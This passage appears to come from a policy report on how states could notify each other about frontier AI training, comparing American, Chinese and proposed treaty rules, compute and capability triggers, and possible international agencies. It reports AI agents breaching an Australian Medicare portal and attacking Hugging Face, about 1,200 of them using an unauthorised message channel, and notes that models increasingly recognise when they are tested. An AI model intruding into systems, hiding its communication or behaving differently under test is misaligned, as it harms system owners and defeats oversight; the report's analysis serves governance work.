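| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | The same | Much the same, but incidents in 72 hours; company registration | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services |
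| Joint Commitment | Six signatory companies | Internal and external audit reports; no legal deadline | A committee of the company's board |
| Voluntary testing agreements | Major new models of companies that agree | Access for testing, before and after release | CAISI |
| China's generative AI and algorithm rules | Public services in mainland China that could influence opinion | Security assessment and filing, in practice before launch | Cyberspace Administration |
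| China's cybersecurity incident rules | Network operators | Serious incidents, mostly within 1 to 4 hours | Cyberspace Administration, police or sector regulators |

### What stays out of the reports

None of these rules or agreements requires a company to tell its government that it is about to start training. The EU's AI Act does require notice of some large models, but as a condition of selling in Europe. For an international system to provide notice before training, states would first have to require companies to report their plans, because otherwise the state of origin would have nothing to send to other states.

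California and New York partly cover internal deployment, while the Chinese measures do not cover it. Even the American summaries may come after internal use has begun, and the Joint Commitment's controls on internal use produce reports only for directors.

These rules mostly leave out military work. Both American laws exclude risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government", and New York's definition of a person includes individuals, companies and other non-governmental bodies, so a model that the Pentagon trained for itself would not be covered. China's measures do not cover a military model either, because the army does not offer it to the public.

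The rules also provide few ways to share information with other countries. California may pass incident reports to its legislature and governor, state agencies and the federal government, but the provision does not mention foreign governments or the internal-use summaries. New York may send both kinds of document to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. The section does not limit this to American entities, so a lawyer could argue that it includes foreign regulators. But the US Constitution bars states from making treaties and requires the consent of Congress for their agreements with foreign powers, so a regular exchange would be legally risky. Narayan proposes a more limited exchange, in which New York would share its reports with other American states through a platform that financial regulators already use. The Chinese measures require officials to keep state and trade secrets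 confidential, and have no procedure for informing other countries.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age reported in November that the Australian government did not hear about it until September. California's 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would have been of little use. A data breach without deaths, injuries or enormous losses probably does not count as one, and even if it did, the law would not have required California to tell Australia.

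### Three dates in the life of the example model

Pre-training the example model takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the American threshold. Post-training counts as well, so the developer would cross the threshold if it used another 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations for that. This is about 1.8 times the compute of the original run, or 93 more days on the same 20,000 chips. Some developers do use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, but we assume this one stays well below the threshold. The table compares what the law would require for this model with what it would require for a larger one.

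| Stage | Example model, trained in California | A model above 10²⁶ from a large Californian developer | Example model, trained in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day of training | Nothing | Nothing about this run; only the company's general framework | Nothing |
| Internal deployment | Nothing | A confidential summary of any risk assessment, up to three months later | Nothing |
| Release | Nothing | A public risk summary, possibly the same day | Security assessment and filing, if the mainland public can use it |

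The result would be almost the same in New York, except that the state would have the company's name and address if the company had built a larger model before. Officials in Washington might have tested the example model before release, if the developer had agreed. They would then know something about its abilities, but perhaps only after the company had used it internally for months.

If later training took the model past 10²⁶ operations, the developer would not have to report crossing that threshold. The public report would be due when the developer next released a new or substantially modified version.

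### Bills before Congress

Three bills would give the federal government much more information. None had become law when Hashim and colleagues compared them on 4 December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system of evaluations and the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

The FRONTIER Act requires the least. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, both backed the version that reached the House in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists that version's contents as model cards (short public descriptions of a model), risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that grow with the size of the developer. That version would also have replaced differing state rules with a national standard. Trahan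 has since removed that override, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, which has no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The government would then know about a covered model before people in other countries could use it, which is early enough to notify other governments before release but not before training. Under both MONITOR and FRONTIER, independent organisations would do the testing.

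The SAFE AI Act would involve the government earliest in a model's development. Its sponsors, the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), followed by a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal as well as external deployment, which would close the largest gap in the present laws. CAISI could also require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' abilities grow, or on the inputs to developing them. A regulator enforcing a limit on inputs such as computation would need to know about large training runs in advance, so this power could produce a notice of training almost as a by-product.

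Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after enactment, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. Any bill that has not passed lapses when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to introduce theirs again. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

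Hashim and colleagues mention no power in any of the three to share test results with other governments. Congress could add one with a short clause, and this would be much easier while it is still writing the confidentiality rules than after companies have handed over their data on the understanding that it won't be shared abroad.

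## Choosing what triggers a notification

A notification scheme needs a trigger, an event or measurement that obliges the state of origin to act. Under the Espoo Convention, a power station triggers notification if it has a heat output of at least 300 megawatts and is likely to cause harm across the border. The neighbouring state cares about the harm, but the megawatt threshold is useful because an engineer can check it from the plans before anyone has studied the emissions.

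There are three main candidate triggers for AI. Training compute is closest to the megawatt figure, because it measures size and a developer can estimate it in advance. A capability trigger depends on what the model can do in tests. A deployment trigger applies when the developer puts the model to use, inside or outside the company.

| Trigger | When the answer is known | Who can check it | Main gaps | Ways round it |
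|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | The government, from plans and records of chip use | Strong models trained cheaply; computation spent in use | Splitting a run; training on a larger model's output |
| Measured capability | During training at the earliest, usually afterwards | Evaluators with access to the model | Abilities that nobody tested for | Half-hearted testing; a model that recognises the test |
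| Deployment | When the developer sets a date | Anyone, for a public release; only insiders, for internal use | Theft or accidents during training and testing | Describing early use as testing |

### Counting the operations

The example model's total of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP is six times its 200 billion active parameters times its 30 trillion tokens. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. The developer has to choose the numbers of parameters and tokens before training starts, so its government could ask for this calculation in advance. A compute threshold also reduces the state's discretion. In the Costa Rican road case, the duty to notify depended on the state of origin's own finding of risk, but under a compute threshold the state must notify once the planned run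 is big enough, regardless of how dangerous it thinks the run is.

There is much less agreement on how big that is. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals published since 2023, with thresholds ranging from 10²¹ FLOP (Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil) to 10²⁵ (the campaign group PauseAI). Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would regulate models from 10²³ and prohibit them above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Governments have chosen high thresholds, such as 10²⁵ in the EU's AI Act.

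The United States set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the 2023 executive order that President Trump later revoked. Because the order covered planned training runs, it is the closest the country has come to requiring notice before training. It also let the Commerce Secretary revise the threshold. California and New York have kept 10²⁶.

The lowest thresholds in the table below come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of AI much more capable than people. The times are for the same 20,000 chips as before, which together perform 8 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second.

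| Threshold (FLOP) | Scheme | Time to reach it | Consequence for the example model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI draft, lower threshold | 21 minutes | A report before the start, if the ban below did not apply |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI draft, upper threshold | 35 hours | Ban on the run |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | 14 days | Extra duties, if the developer offers the model in the EU |
| 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Bilge's draft treaty | 36 days | Ban on the model |
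| 10²⁶ | US order of 2023 (revoked); California and New York | 145 days | None, because training stops after 52 days |

So the same model is illegal under two of these schemes and too small to mention under another.

Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether to count computation used after pre-training. California's total includes later training, so a developer there can't lower its total by moving work out of the first run. Number formats also affect the count. Chips can do arithmetic faster with less precise numbers, and if a rule converted these operations into a smaller number of standard ones, a developer could lower its total without training any less. The MIRI draft therefore counts the actual operations or the standard equivalent, whichever is higher.

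Splitting a run is harder to prevent. The MIRI thresholds apply to each "training run", which the draft defines as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters. A developer could train the same model in many small runs and argue that each is a separate process. A rule based on the model's cumulative training compute would rule out this argument.

### A ban at 10²⁴

The draft by Scher and colleagues goes beyond notification and would have a coalition led by the United States and China ban every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. They think that AI companies are not on track to make superintelligence safe, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable.

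A state would have to report any training run above 10²² FLOP to the coalition's technical body before starting it. The report would include all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing. This is a licensing requirement, which is much stronger than the duty to notify under the International Law Commission's articles. Runs below the threshold would need neither a report nor approval.

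The example model is 36 times over the limit, so its developer could not apply for approval to train it unless the technical body authorised a special exception. If the developer had trained it before the agreement, people could keep using it, but no post-training run could exceed 10²³ FLOP. That is less than 0.3% of the computation used in pre-training, or about three and a half hours on the same chips.

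Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but they limit training computation because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and a limit set too high could be disastrous. It is slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that they describe as near the state of the art in August 2025. They set it below that figure to leave room for better training methods. They also want to stop before a dangerous model exists, because afterwards governments would have to police its use as well as training.

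The lower threshold, 10²² operations, has a practical basis. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach it in about a week. A hobbyist would be unlikely to do that by accident, and models trained with this much computation have so far seemed harmless. The same chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so breaking the ban with a small secret cluster would be slow.

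Limits this low have obvious drawbacks. By the draft's count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ by mid-2025, and Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would mean forgoing useful AI and giving up the American lead. They answer that arms control treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, made navies scrap dozens of large warships. They also concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

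For notification, 10²² looks too low. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends compute thresholds partly because they burden so few companies, each training a frontier model only once or twice a year. That advantage disappears if a university group using sixteen chips for a week has to file a report. A ban may need a threshold this low to catch violations early, but notification depends on officials in other countries reading what they receive, and thousands of notices about harmless models would make that less likely.

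### Why the number goes out of date

A compute threshold is useful only as long as more compute correlates with more dangerous capabilities. The correlation exists, but it keeps changing, and a fixed threshold covers fewer of the models that matter over time.

Better training methods are the main reason. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates from threefold to 60-fold a year. At the threefold rate, a developer could match the example model with less than 10²⁵ FLOP after about 14 months, and with less than 10²⁴ after a little over three years. At the 60-fold rate, reaching the first level would take under four months and the second under eleven.

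Someone therefore has to keep lowering the threshold. Miotti and Wasil's treaty would require states to meet at least once a year to review it. After a year, the old threshold would be three times too high on the slow estimate and sixty times too high on the fast one. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months, which would keep the error to about a factor of two even on the fast estimate. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body make urgent changes at once, subject to approval by the United States and China after thirty days.

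Regular reviews won't catch a sudden jump in training efficiency. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2. Because of such jumps, their agreement would also ban some research into better training methods, which is one of its most controversial parts. *The Closing Window* warns that if the computation needed keeps falling, a single consumer graphics card could eventually be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A notification threshold based on counting operations would then be pointless.

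Reinforcement learning also weakens the link, because a given amount of computation can add much more ability at one stage of training than at another. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast in the two years from April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with more reinforcement learning and the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The timing doesn't prove the cause, but other evidence points the same way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all the improvement came from later training and the move to reasoning models.

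A developer can also use distillation, which means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this as a way to get comparable ability from much less computation and stay under a threshold. A rule could add the larger model's computation to the smaller one's total, but much ordinary text on the internet now comes from AI models, so officials would have to decide how much of it counts. Fine-tuning takes even less computation than distillation, typically under 1% of pre-training, which for the example model would be less than 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

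A training total also leaves out the computation used to run the model. The example model needs roughly 4 × 10¹¹ operations to produce a token, so a hundred-token answer takes 4 × 10¹³. A million tokens of reasoning about a hard problem take ten thousand times as much and may achieve far more. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing threshold laws and found that none attaches a duty to this kind of computation. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a weighted sum of the logarithms of training computation and running computation. That might be a better guide to ability, but the developer can't know the running computation before training, because customers decide how long the model works on their problems.

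The computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She is right if the threshold is supposed to separate safe models from dangerous ones. Heim and Koessler defend a more modest use of thresholds as an "initial filter" for models that deserve a closer look. Most of the evidence about drift is compatible with that use if the threshold is revised often enough.

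### Testing what the model can do

A capability trigger is closer to the legal duty, which depends on the risk of harm. Scholefield and colleagues base their *Conditional AI Safety Treaty* on one. A model first enters their proposed system by crossing a compute threshold, which national AI safety institutes set and revise. The institutes or other public bodies then test the model at intervals during development, with enough access to examine its internal workings, and must be convinced that it does not pose an unacceptable risk. If they find that it does, member governments must ensure that development pauses.

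Under this treaty, the example model's developer could start training without the approval that the MIRI draft requires, but it might have to stop on day 30 because of a test result. The list of treaty provisions doesn't include a requirement to notify every other state, although a drafter could easily add one that applies when evaluators reach a finding.

Evaluation results are hard to rely on. Scholefield and colleagues say that small changes to a test's wording can change the result a good deal, and that nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. The UK's institute has said that its evaluations can't certify a model as safe. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, says that a model's failure on a test deserves more weight than its success. A model that can't answer hard questions about biology probably can't help a novice make a weapon, but one that can answer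 them may still be of little help in a laboratory.

A treaty that required notice only after evaluators had proved danger would therefore produce very few notices, and those would probably come late. A better treaty would require notice unless tests can rule out the danger. Tests provide stronger evidence of safety than of danger, since a model's failure on an easy test suggests that it lacks the dangerous capability. This rule would also produce false alarms, but a mistaken notice does much less harm than a mistaken order to stop training.

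Tests are also running out of difficult tasks. METR, which tests how long a task AI models can complete, found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks (reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*). METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A notification trigger doesn't work if it is set above the test's limit, since no model can score 20 hours on a test that stops at 16.

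Access to evidence is another constraint. METR had unusually high access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. A foreign government that received such a report would learn METR's conclusions but little about the reasons for them.

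### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested a measure that falls somewhere between computation and capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, and published OpenAI's own figures.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, with lower values meaning better predictions. For each token, the model gives a probability *p* to the token that comes next. The loss is the average of −log *p* over all the tokens, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

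Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. Pachocki also predicts in that passage that models will more often recognise when they are being tested, which is a reason to want a measure that doesn't depend on tests of behaviour.

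This proposal was for pacing AI development among companies and did not include notices between states, but a treaty could also use perplexity as a trigger. Perplexity would reflect improvements in pre-training methods, which a count of operations misses. If a developer makes each operation twice as effective, perplexity falls even though the FLOP total stays the same.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's loss curve, and called loss an excellent research tool. His main objection was that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability.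 GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning.

Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how fast capability rises over time among models with equal perplexity, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Their capability rose by 6.9 points a year on Epoch's index, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall, or 52% as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the result carries over to the leading closed models, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The limit would also be a poor notification trigger on its own, because about half of the improvement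 could happen without setting it off.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that, but subtler tricks, such as an unusual training objective, would be harder to tell from honest engineering.

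Even honest perplexity figures aren't directly comparable across models. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token. This objection seems the easiest to answer, since Ivanov corrected for such differences and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily make a common test set.

Finally, Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour, and fears that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more of it. Larsen and colleagues favour the limit, with an impartial body to judge compliance, but they worry that researchers would keep finding better methods that go unused during the pause, so a company that later broke the limit could catch up very quickly.

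These last two arguments are weaker against notification. A notice does not stop the run, so few improvements accumulate unused, and a company has less reason to redesign its training to avoid filing one. But a compute threshold would still miss reinforcement learning. Kaplan would add measures of the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A treaty that adopted all of these would rely mostly on a capability trigger.

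### Waiting for deployment

Release is the easiest event to verify, because the developer announces it and foreign officials can try the model. But by then the developer has already paid to develop the model, thieves have had months to steal the weights, and staff may have been using the model for some time. If the developer publishes the weights, no later notice could help.

Internal deployment would be a better trigger if people outside the company could see it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world can't currently see what happens inside AI companies. It proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its own risk teams. These evaluators could tell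 a government when internal use had begun, but so far no law requires Anthropic to give them access.

A treaty would also have to define internal deployment. The OpenAI agents that hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026 were mostly copies of an unreleased model under test. A rule about release would not have applied, and OpenAI could have argued that testing a model is different from deploying it. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) address a similar problem, which is that companies could relabel their work to avoid limits on computation. They would rather count some harmless activity than miss harmful activity. A treaty that took this approach would treat any internal use as deployment unless the model is isolated and evaluators are testing it. Even this definition might not cover the Hugging Face case, since the agents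 were supposed to be isolated.

### A first notice and a fuller one

A scheme could combine the early warning of a compute trigger with the better information from tests. The state of origin would send a short notice when a developer planned a training run above a compute threshold. It would send a fuller notice if later tests could not rule out a listed danger, such as serious help with making a pathogen.

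Existing proposals contain much of this. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would use compute thresholds to trigger a risk assessment before a training run begins. Scholefield and colleagues use a compute threshold to decide which models evaluators must test. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) keeps compute as the main trigger because tests may miss unknown risks, but would use test results to correct the threshold over time.

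A threshold of 10²⁵ would require a first notice before the example model is trained. A threshold of 10²⁶ would not, so other states might hear nothing until someone tested the finished model. Since a short notice takes little effort and delays nothing, 10²⁵ seems the better starting point, with reviews every few months.

If the developer then used the example model's output to train a smaller model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it would not have to file a first notice for the smaller model. If only large models had to be tested, it would not have to file a fuller notice either. A drafter could close most of this gap by requiring any developer that has ever crossed the threshold to test all its later models, whatever their size. That rule would still not cover a developer that had never crossed the threshold and retrained someone else's open-weight model.

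If the developer later spends another 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on reinforcement learning for the released model, the total rises to 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but this triggers no new notification because the model was already over the threshold. Yet the jump from GPT-4o to o1 suggests that such a round can matter more than a new pre-training run. The developer should therefore repeat the tests after each substantial round, and the state should send a new notice if the results are materially worse. This would also give a workable meaning to "major change", which the parties to the Espoo Convention are still debating for old reactors.

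The tests also need a deadline, or a developer could avoid a bad result by delaying them. The natural deadline is internal deployment, so the developer would have to finish testing before its staff gave the model real work or access to real systems. The government would have to send any fuller notice by then. If the results were unclear, it would send the notice anyway.

The state of origin would still decide whether the tests had ruled out a danger, and it might be too lenient with its own company. But the affected states would already know from the first notice that a large model was coming, and they could ask for the test results. Nicaragua, by contrast, had to prove its case about the road without an assessment to look at.

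## Deciding who receives the notification

When Costa Rica built its road, Nicaragua was the only state it had to consider notifying. For the example model, the state of origin might have to consider notifying all 192 other members of the United Nations.

Drafters can choose from four main recipients: the states likely to suffer harm, all states, an international agency, or a small network of government testing institutes. They can combine these, for instance by having an agency forward each notice to every state. The best recipient for a notice before training may be the wrong one for an alert after an incident.

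### Neighbours before and after an incident

The International Law Commission's articles require notice to the state likely to be affected. That state has the most to lose and knows its own weak points, and talks are easier between two governments than among two hundred. This method works for a power station because engineers can predict from the wind where the smoke will go.

Nobody can do the same for the example model before its release. If a criminal uses it to attack a hospital network, the criminal chooses the country and may not have chosen one yet. States with many users or old software are probably more exposed, but that is a much rougher guide than wind direction. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman warns in *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2021) that it may be impossible to link a harmful AI system to any particular jurisdiction. An affected state would then not know which government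 should have notified it.

Assessing the risk to each country separately can also lead a state of origin to notify nobody. Suppose the example model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a disaster in some foreign country, and all 192 countries are equally likely to be the victim. The risk to each is then about 1 in 192,000. The state could decide that no single risk was significant, although it would not accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster at home.

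The neighbour model works much better after an incident. No assessment would have singled out Australia before an OpenAI agent breached the data portal of Medicare, its public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. Afterwards, it was obvious that the Australian government needed to know, although it did not hear until September. Information Age reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

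Even if the Commission's articles had applied, they might not have helped Australia if the effects were minor, because they cover significant harm and require rapid notice only in an emergency. A better rule for AI agents would require an alert whenever an agent enters a system in another state without permission, however small the damage seems. The government whose system was entered can judge the damage better than the developer can.

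OpenAI was much quicker in July, when its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to the company's account in *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), a Turkish-language news report from Perspektif, it stopped the tests on 19 July after a security alert and connected them to the attack the next day. It told Hugging Face, and made the link public on 21 July. So a developer can give notice within a day or two of understanding what has happened. But a deadline that runs from discovery would not speed up discovery itself, so developers would also need a duty to check what their agents have been doing.

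Even then, the list of victims may be incomplete. Perspektif summarises the findings of investigators from METR and Redwood Research, who counted about 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message channel and about 700 in the attack. The investigators examined a limited period and could not trace everything because there was so much data. In such a case, the state of origin should alert the known victims at once, then warn other states whose systems the agents could have reached.

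### A resolution about the high seas

The nearest legal model for notifying everyone is *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025), a resolution that the Institute of International Law adopted at its session in Rabat. The Institute, better known as the Institut de Droit International, is a private association of international lawyers, so its resolutions do not bind states.

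The resolution covers the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace. If there are plausible indications that a planned activity may harm the environment there, the state responsible must have the risk assessed before it allows the activity. If the assessment shows a risk, article 6 requires the state to notify all other states, directly or through an international organisation. It must also consult them about prevention and publish the information as far as possible. Under article 7, the state owes these duties to the international community as a whole, and any state can take action over a breach.

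Some of the reasoning also applies to AI. A state has to tell everyone about a risk to the high seas because there is no neighbour to tell, and there is no identifiable neighbour before the example model's release either. The 1 in 192,000 problem disappears if the state of origin has to consider the total risk instead of each country's share. Giving any state the right to complain would be just as useful, since Kenya could hardly prove a special injury from a model that nobody has used yet.

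The resolution also closes the gap in the Costa Rican case, where there was no duty to notify without an assessment. Under article 6, a state must also notify others if it learns of the risk by other means, even if the activity has already begun. A government that learned of a model's dangerous ability from a whistleblower six months after release would have to notify other states.

But the resolution does not legally cover AI. It defines the environment as natural elements such as water, air, soil, plants and animals, and it deals with places that belong to no state. An AI model is likely to do harm inside some state's territory, to people whose own government can complain. Most of the internet's servers and many of its cables are also in some state's territory, which weakens the comparison between the internet and a shared space like the high seas.

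The argument for a duty to everyone also rests on a common interest, which the Institute finds in preserving natural systems for present and future generations. There is plainly a similar common interest in preventing an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over AI, but it's harder to see one in preventing fraud against pensioners in a single country. A drafter could therefore apply the Institute's rule to the gravest risks and leave the rest to ordinary notice between the states concerned. Even for the gravest risks, an affected state could not rely on the resolution as existing law. The Institute itself describes its work as partly the "progressive development" of the rules, which means extending them beyond existing law.

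### Asking for a notice that never came

Article 11 of the International Law Commission's articles allows a state that has received no notification to request it if the state has reasonable grounds to believe that an activity elsewhere may pose a risk of significant harm to it. It must send a documented explanation of those grounds. If the state of origin still thinks it owes no notification, it must give documented reasons within a reasonable time, and the other state can then insist on consultations. During the consultations, the state of origin must, on request, arrange feasible measures to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable period.

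This right is fairly strong for a country that can see a factory being built across the river, but it is harder to use for AI because training is secret. Suppose officials in Kenya suspect that a Californian company is training the example model. They could cite the company's public statements, its chip purchases and the test results of its previous model, but they would also have to argue that the model threatened Kenya in particular. They would know nothing of a model that the company had kept for internal use.

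A public register of large training runs would make the right much more useful. An entry with the developer's name, the planned computation and the expected dates would give any state a basis for a request. A state of origin could then receive too many requests, because it can't hold 192 separate consultations about one model. A treaty could let groups of states ask together, or have an international body ask for them.

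### What an agency would do with a notice

Most proposals for an international AI agency take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. Haydn Belfield's version, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes the most use of notifications. His International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor whether states and companies follow them, and promote access to AI and its benefits. It would grow in five phases out of cooperation between national testing institutes, beginning with tests of new models and ending with trial inspections of data centres.

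In the second phase, an institute that had learned from a company when it planned to start a training run could pass the date on to the others. This would amount to prior notification, though only to institutes in the network. In the fourth phase, monitors would check whether the developer of a model already on the market had notified the right government and shared its risk assessments. For the example model, an American institute would tell its partners about the planned run, and the agency would later check for the notification and risk assessments. This check takes little effort, but it can catch a missing notice only for models that a company eventually releases.

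Belfield compares this with an earlier proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues for an organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions. It would check whether the United States had a working system for collecting and sending notices, without needing to read a notice about the example model. This would take fewer staff and expose fewer secrets, but it would give Australia no warning about any particular model.

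In 2021, before the debate over compute thresholds for chatbots, Chesterman proposed an agency mainly to enforce "red lines" against things like weaponised or uncontainable AI. Such an agency would check each notice against a list of prohibitions. The example model would concern it only if the plans or test results suggested that the model might violate one. Chesterman expects states to handle most ordinary regulation.

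Belfield recounts that in 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed an international organisation with exclusive control over atomic power, and the Soviet Union rejected it. The IAEA came out of President Eisenhower's more modest offer in 1953 to help states with peaceful uses if they gave up seeking the bomb. This gave countries without a nuclear industry a reason to join, and by Belfield's count 178 of the UN's 193 members now belong. A country with no frontier developers would have less reason to join an AI agency that sent it only warnings.

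Other authors would start with a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and leaves the details to later protocols, as the 1992 climate convention does. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas have argued for one on AI, as have Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Such a treaty's main decision-making body is normally a conference of the parties, which tends to meet about once a year. The conference would be a good place to agree on a notification protocol and update its compute threshold, but it could not deal with individual notices, because developers could plan, train and release the example model between two meetings. A permanent secretariat would have to receive the notices and send them on.

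The United Nations has a similar timing problem. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the UN dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 as the first international AI forum to give all 193 member states a seat. The next session is in New York in May 2027. A developer could pre-train the example model, which takes 52 days, five times between the two sessions.

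Politics may be a greater obstacle than design. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that enforceable agreements are currently untenable for both the United States and China. The United States has no incentive to constrain its industry through a treaty when it can regulate at home, and China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights and training processes. China's objection is to inspection, so an agency that only received and forwarded notices would avoid most of it. The American objection is harder to avoid because it applies to almost any duty owed to other states.

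### The Call for Control

The newest idea for an international body came on 21 September 2026, when the leaders of Norway and Finland launched a short appeal during the UN General Assembly, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

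Published counts of the signatories differ, mainly because the Call stayed open and both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed it. At the launch there were 22 leaders from 20 countries, including the two Finnish leaders and the president of the European Commission, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. Perspektif reported that by 25 September the Norwegian government's updated list had representatives of 26 countries plus the Commission president. France had joined on 23 September. The United States, China and the United Kingdom had not joined, although Stanciuc notes that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a separate global agreement during the UK's G20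 presidency.

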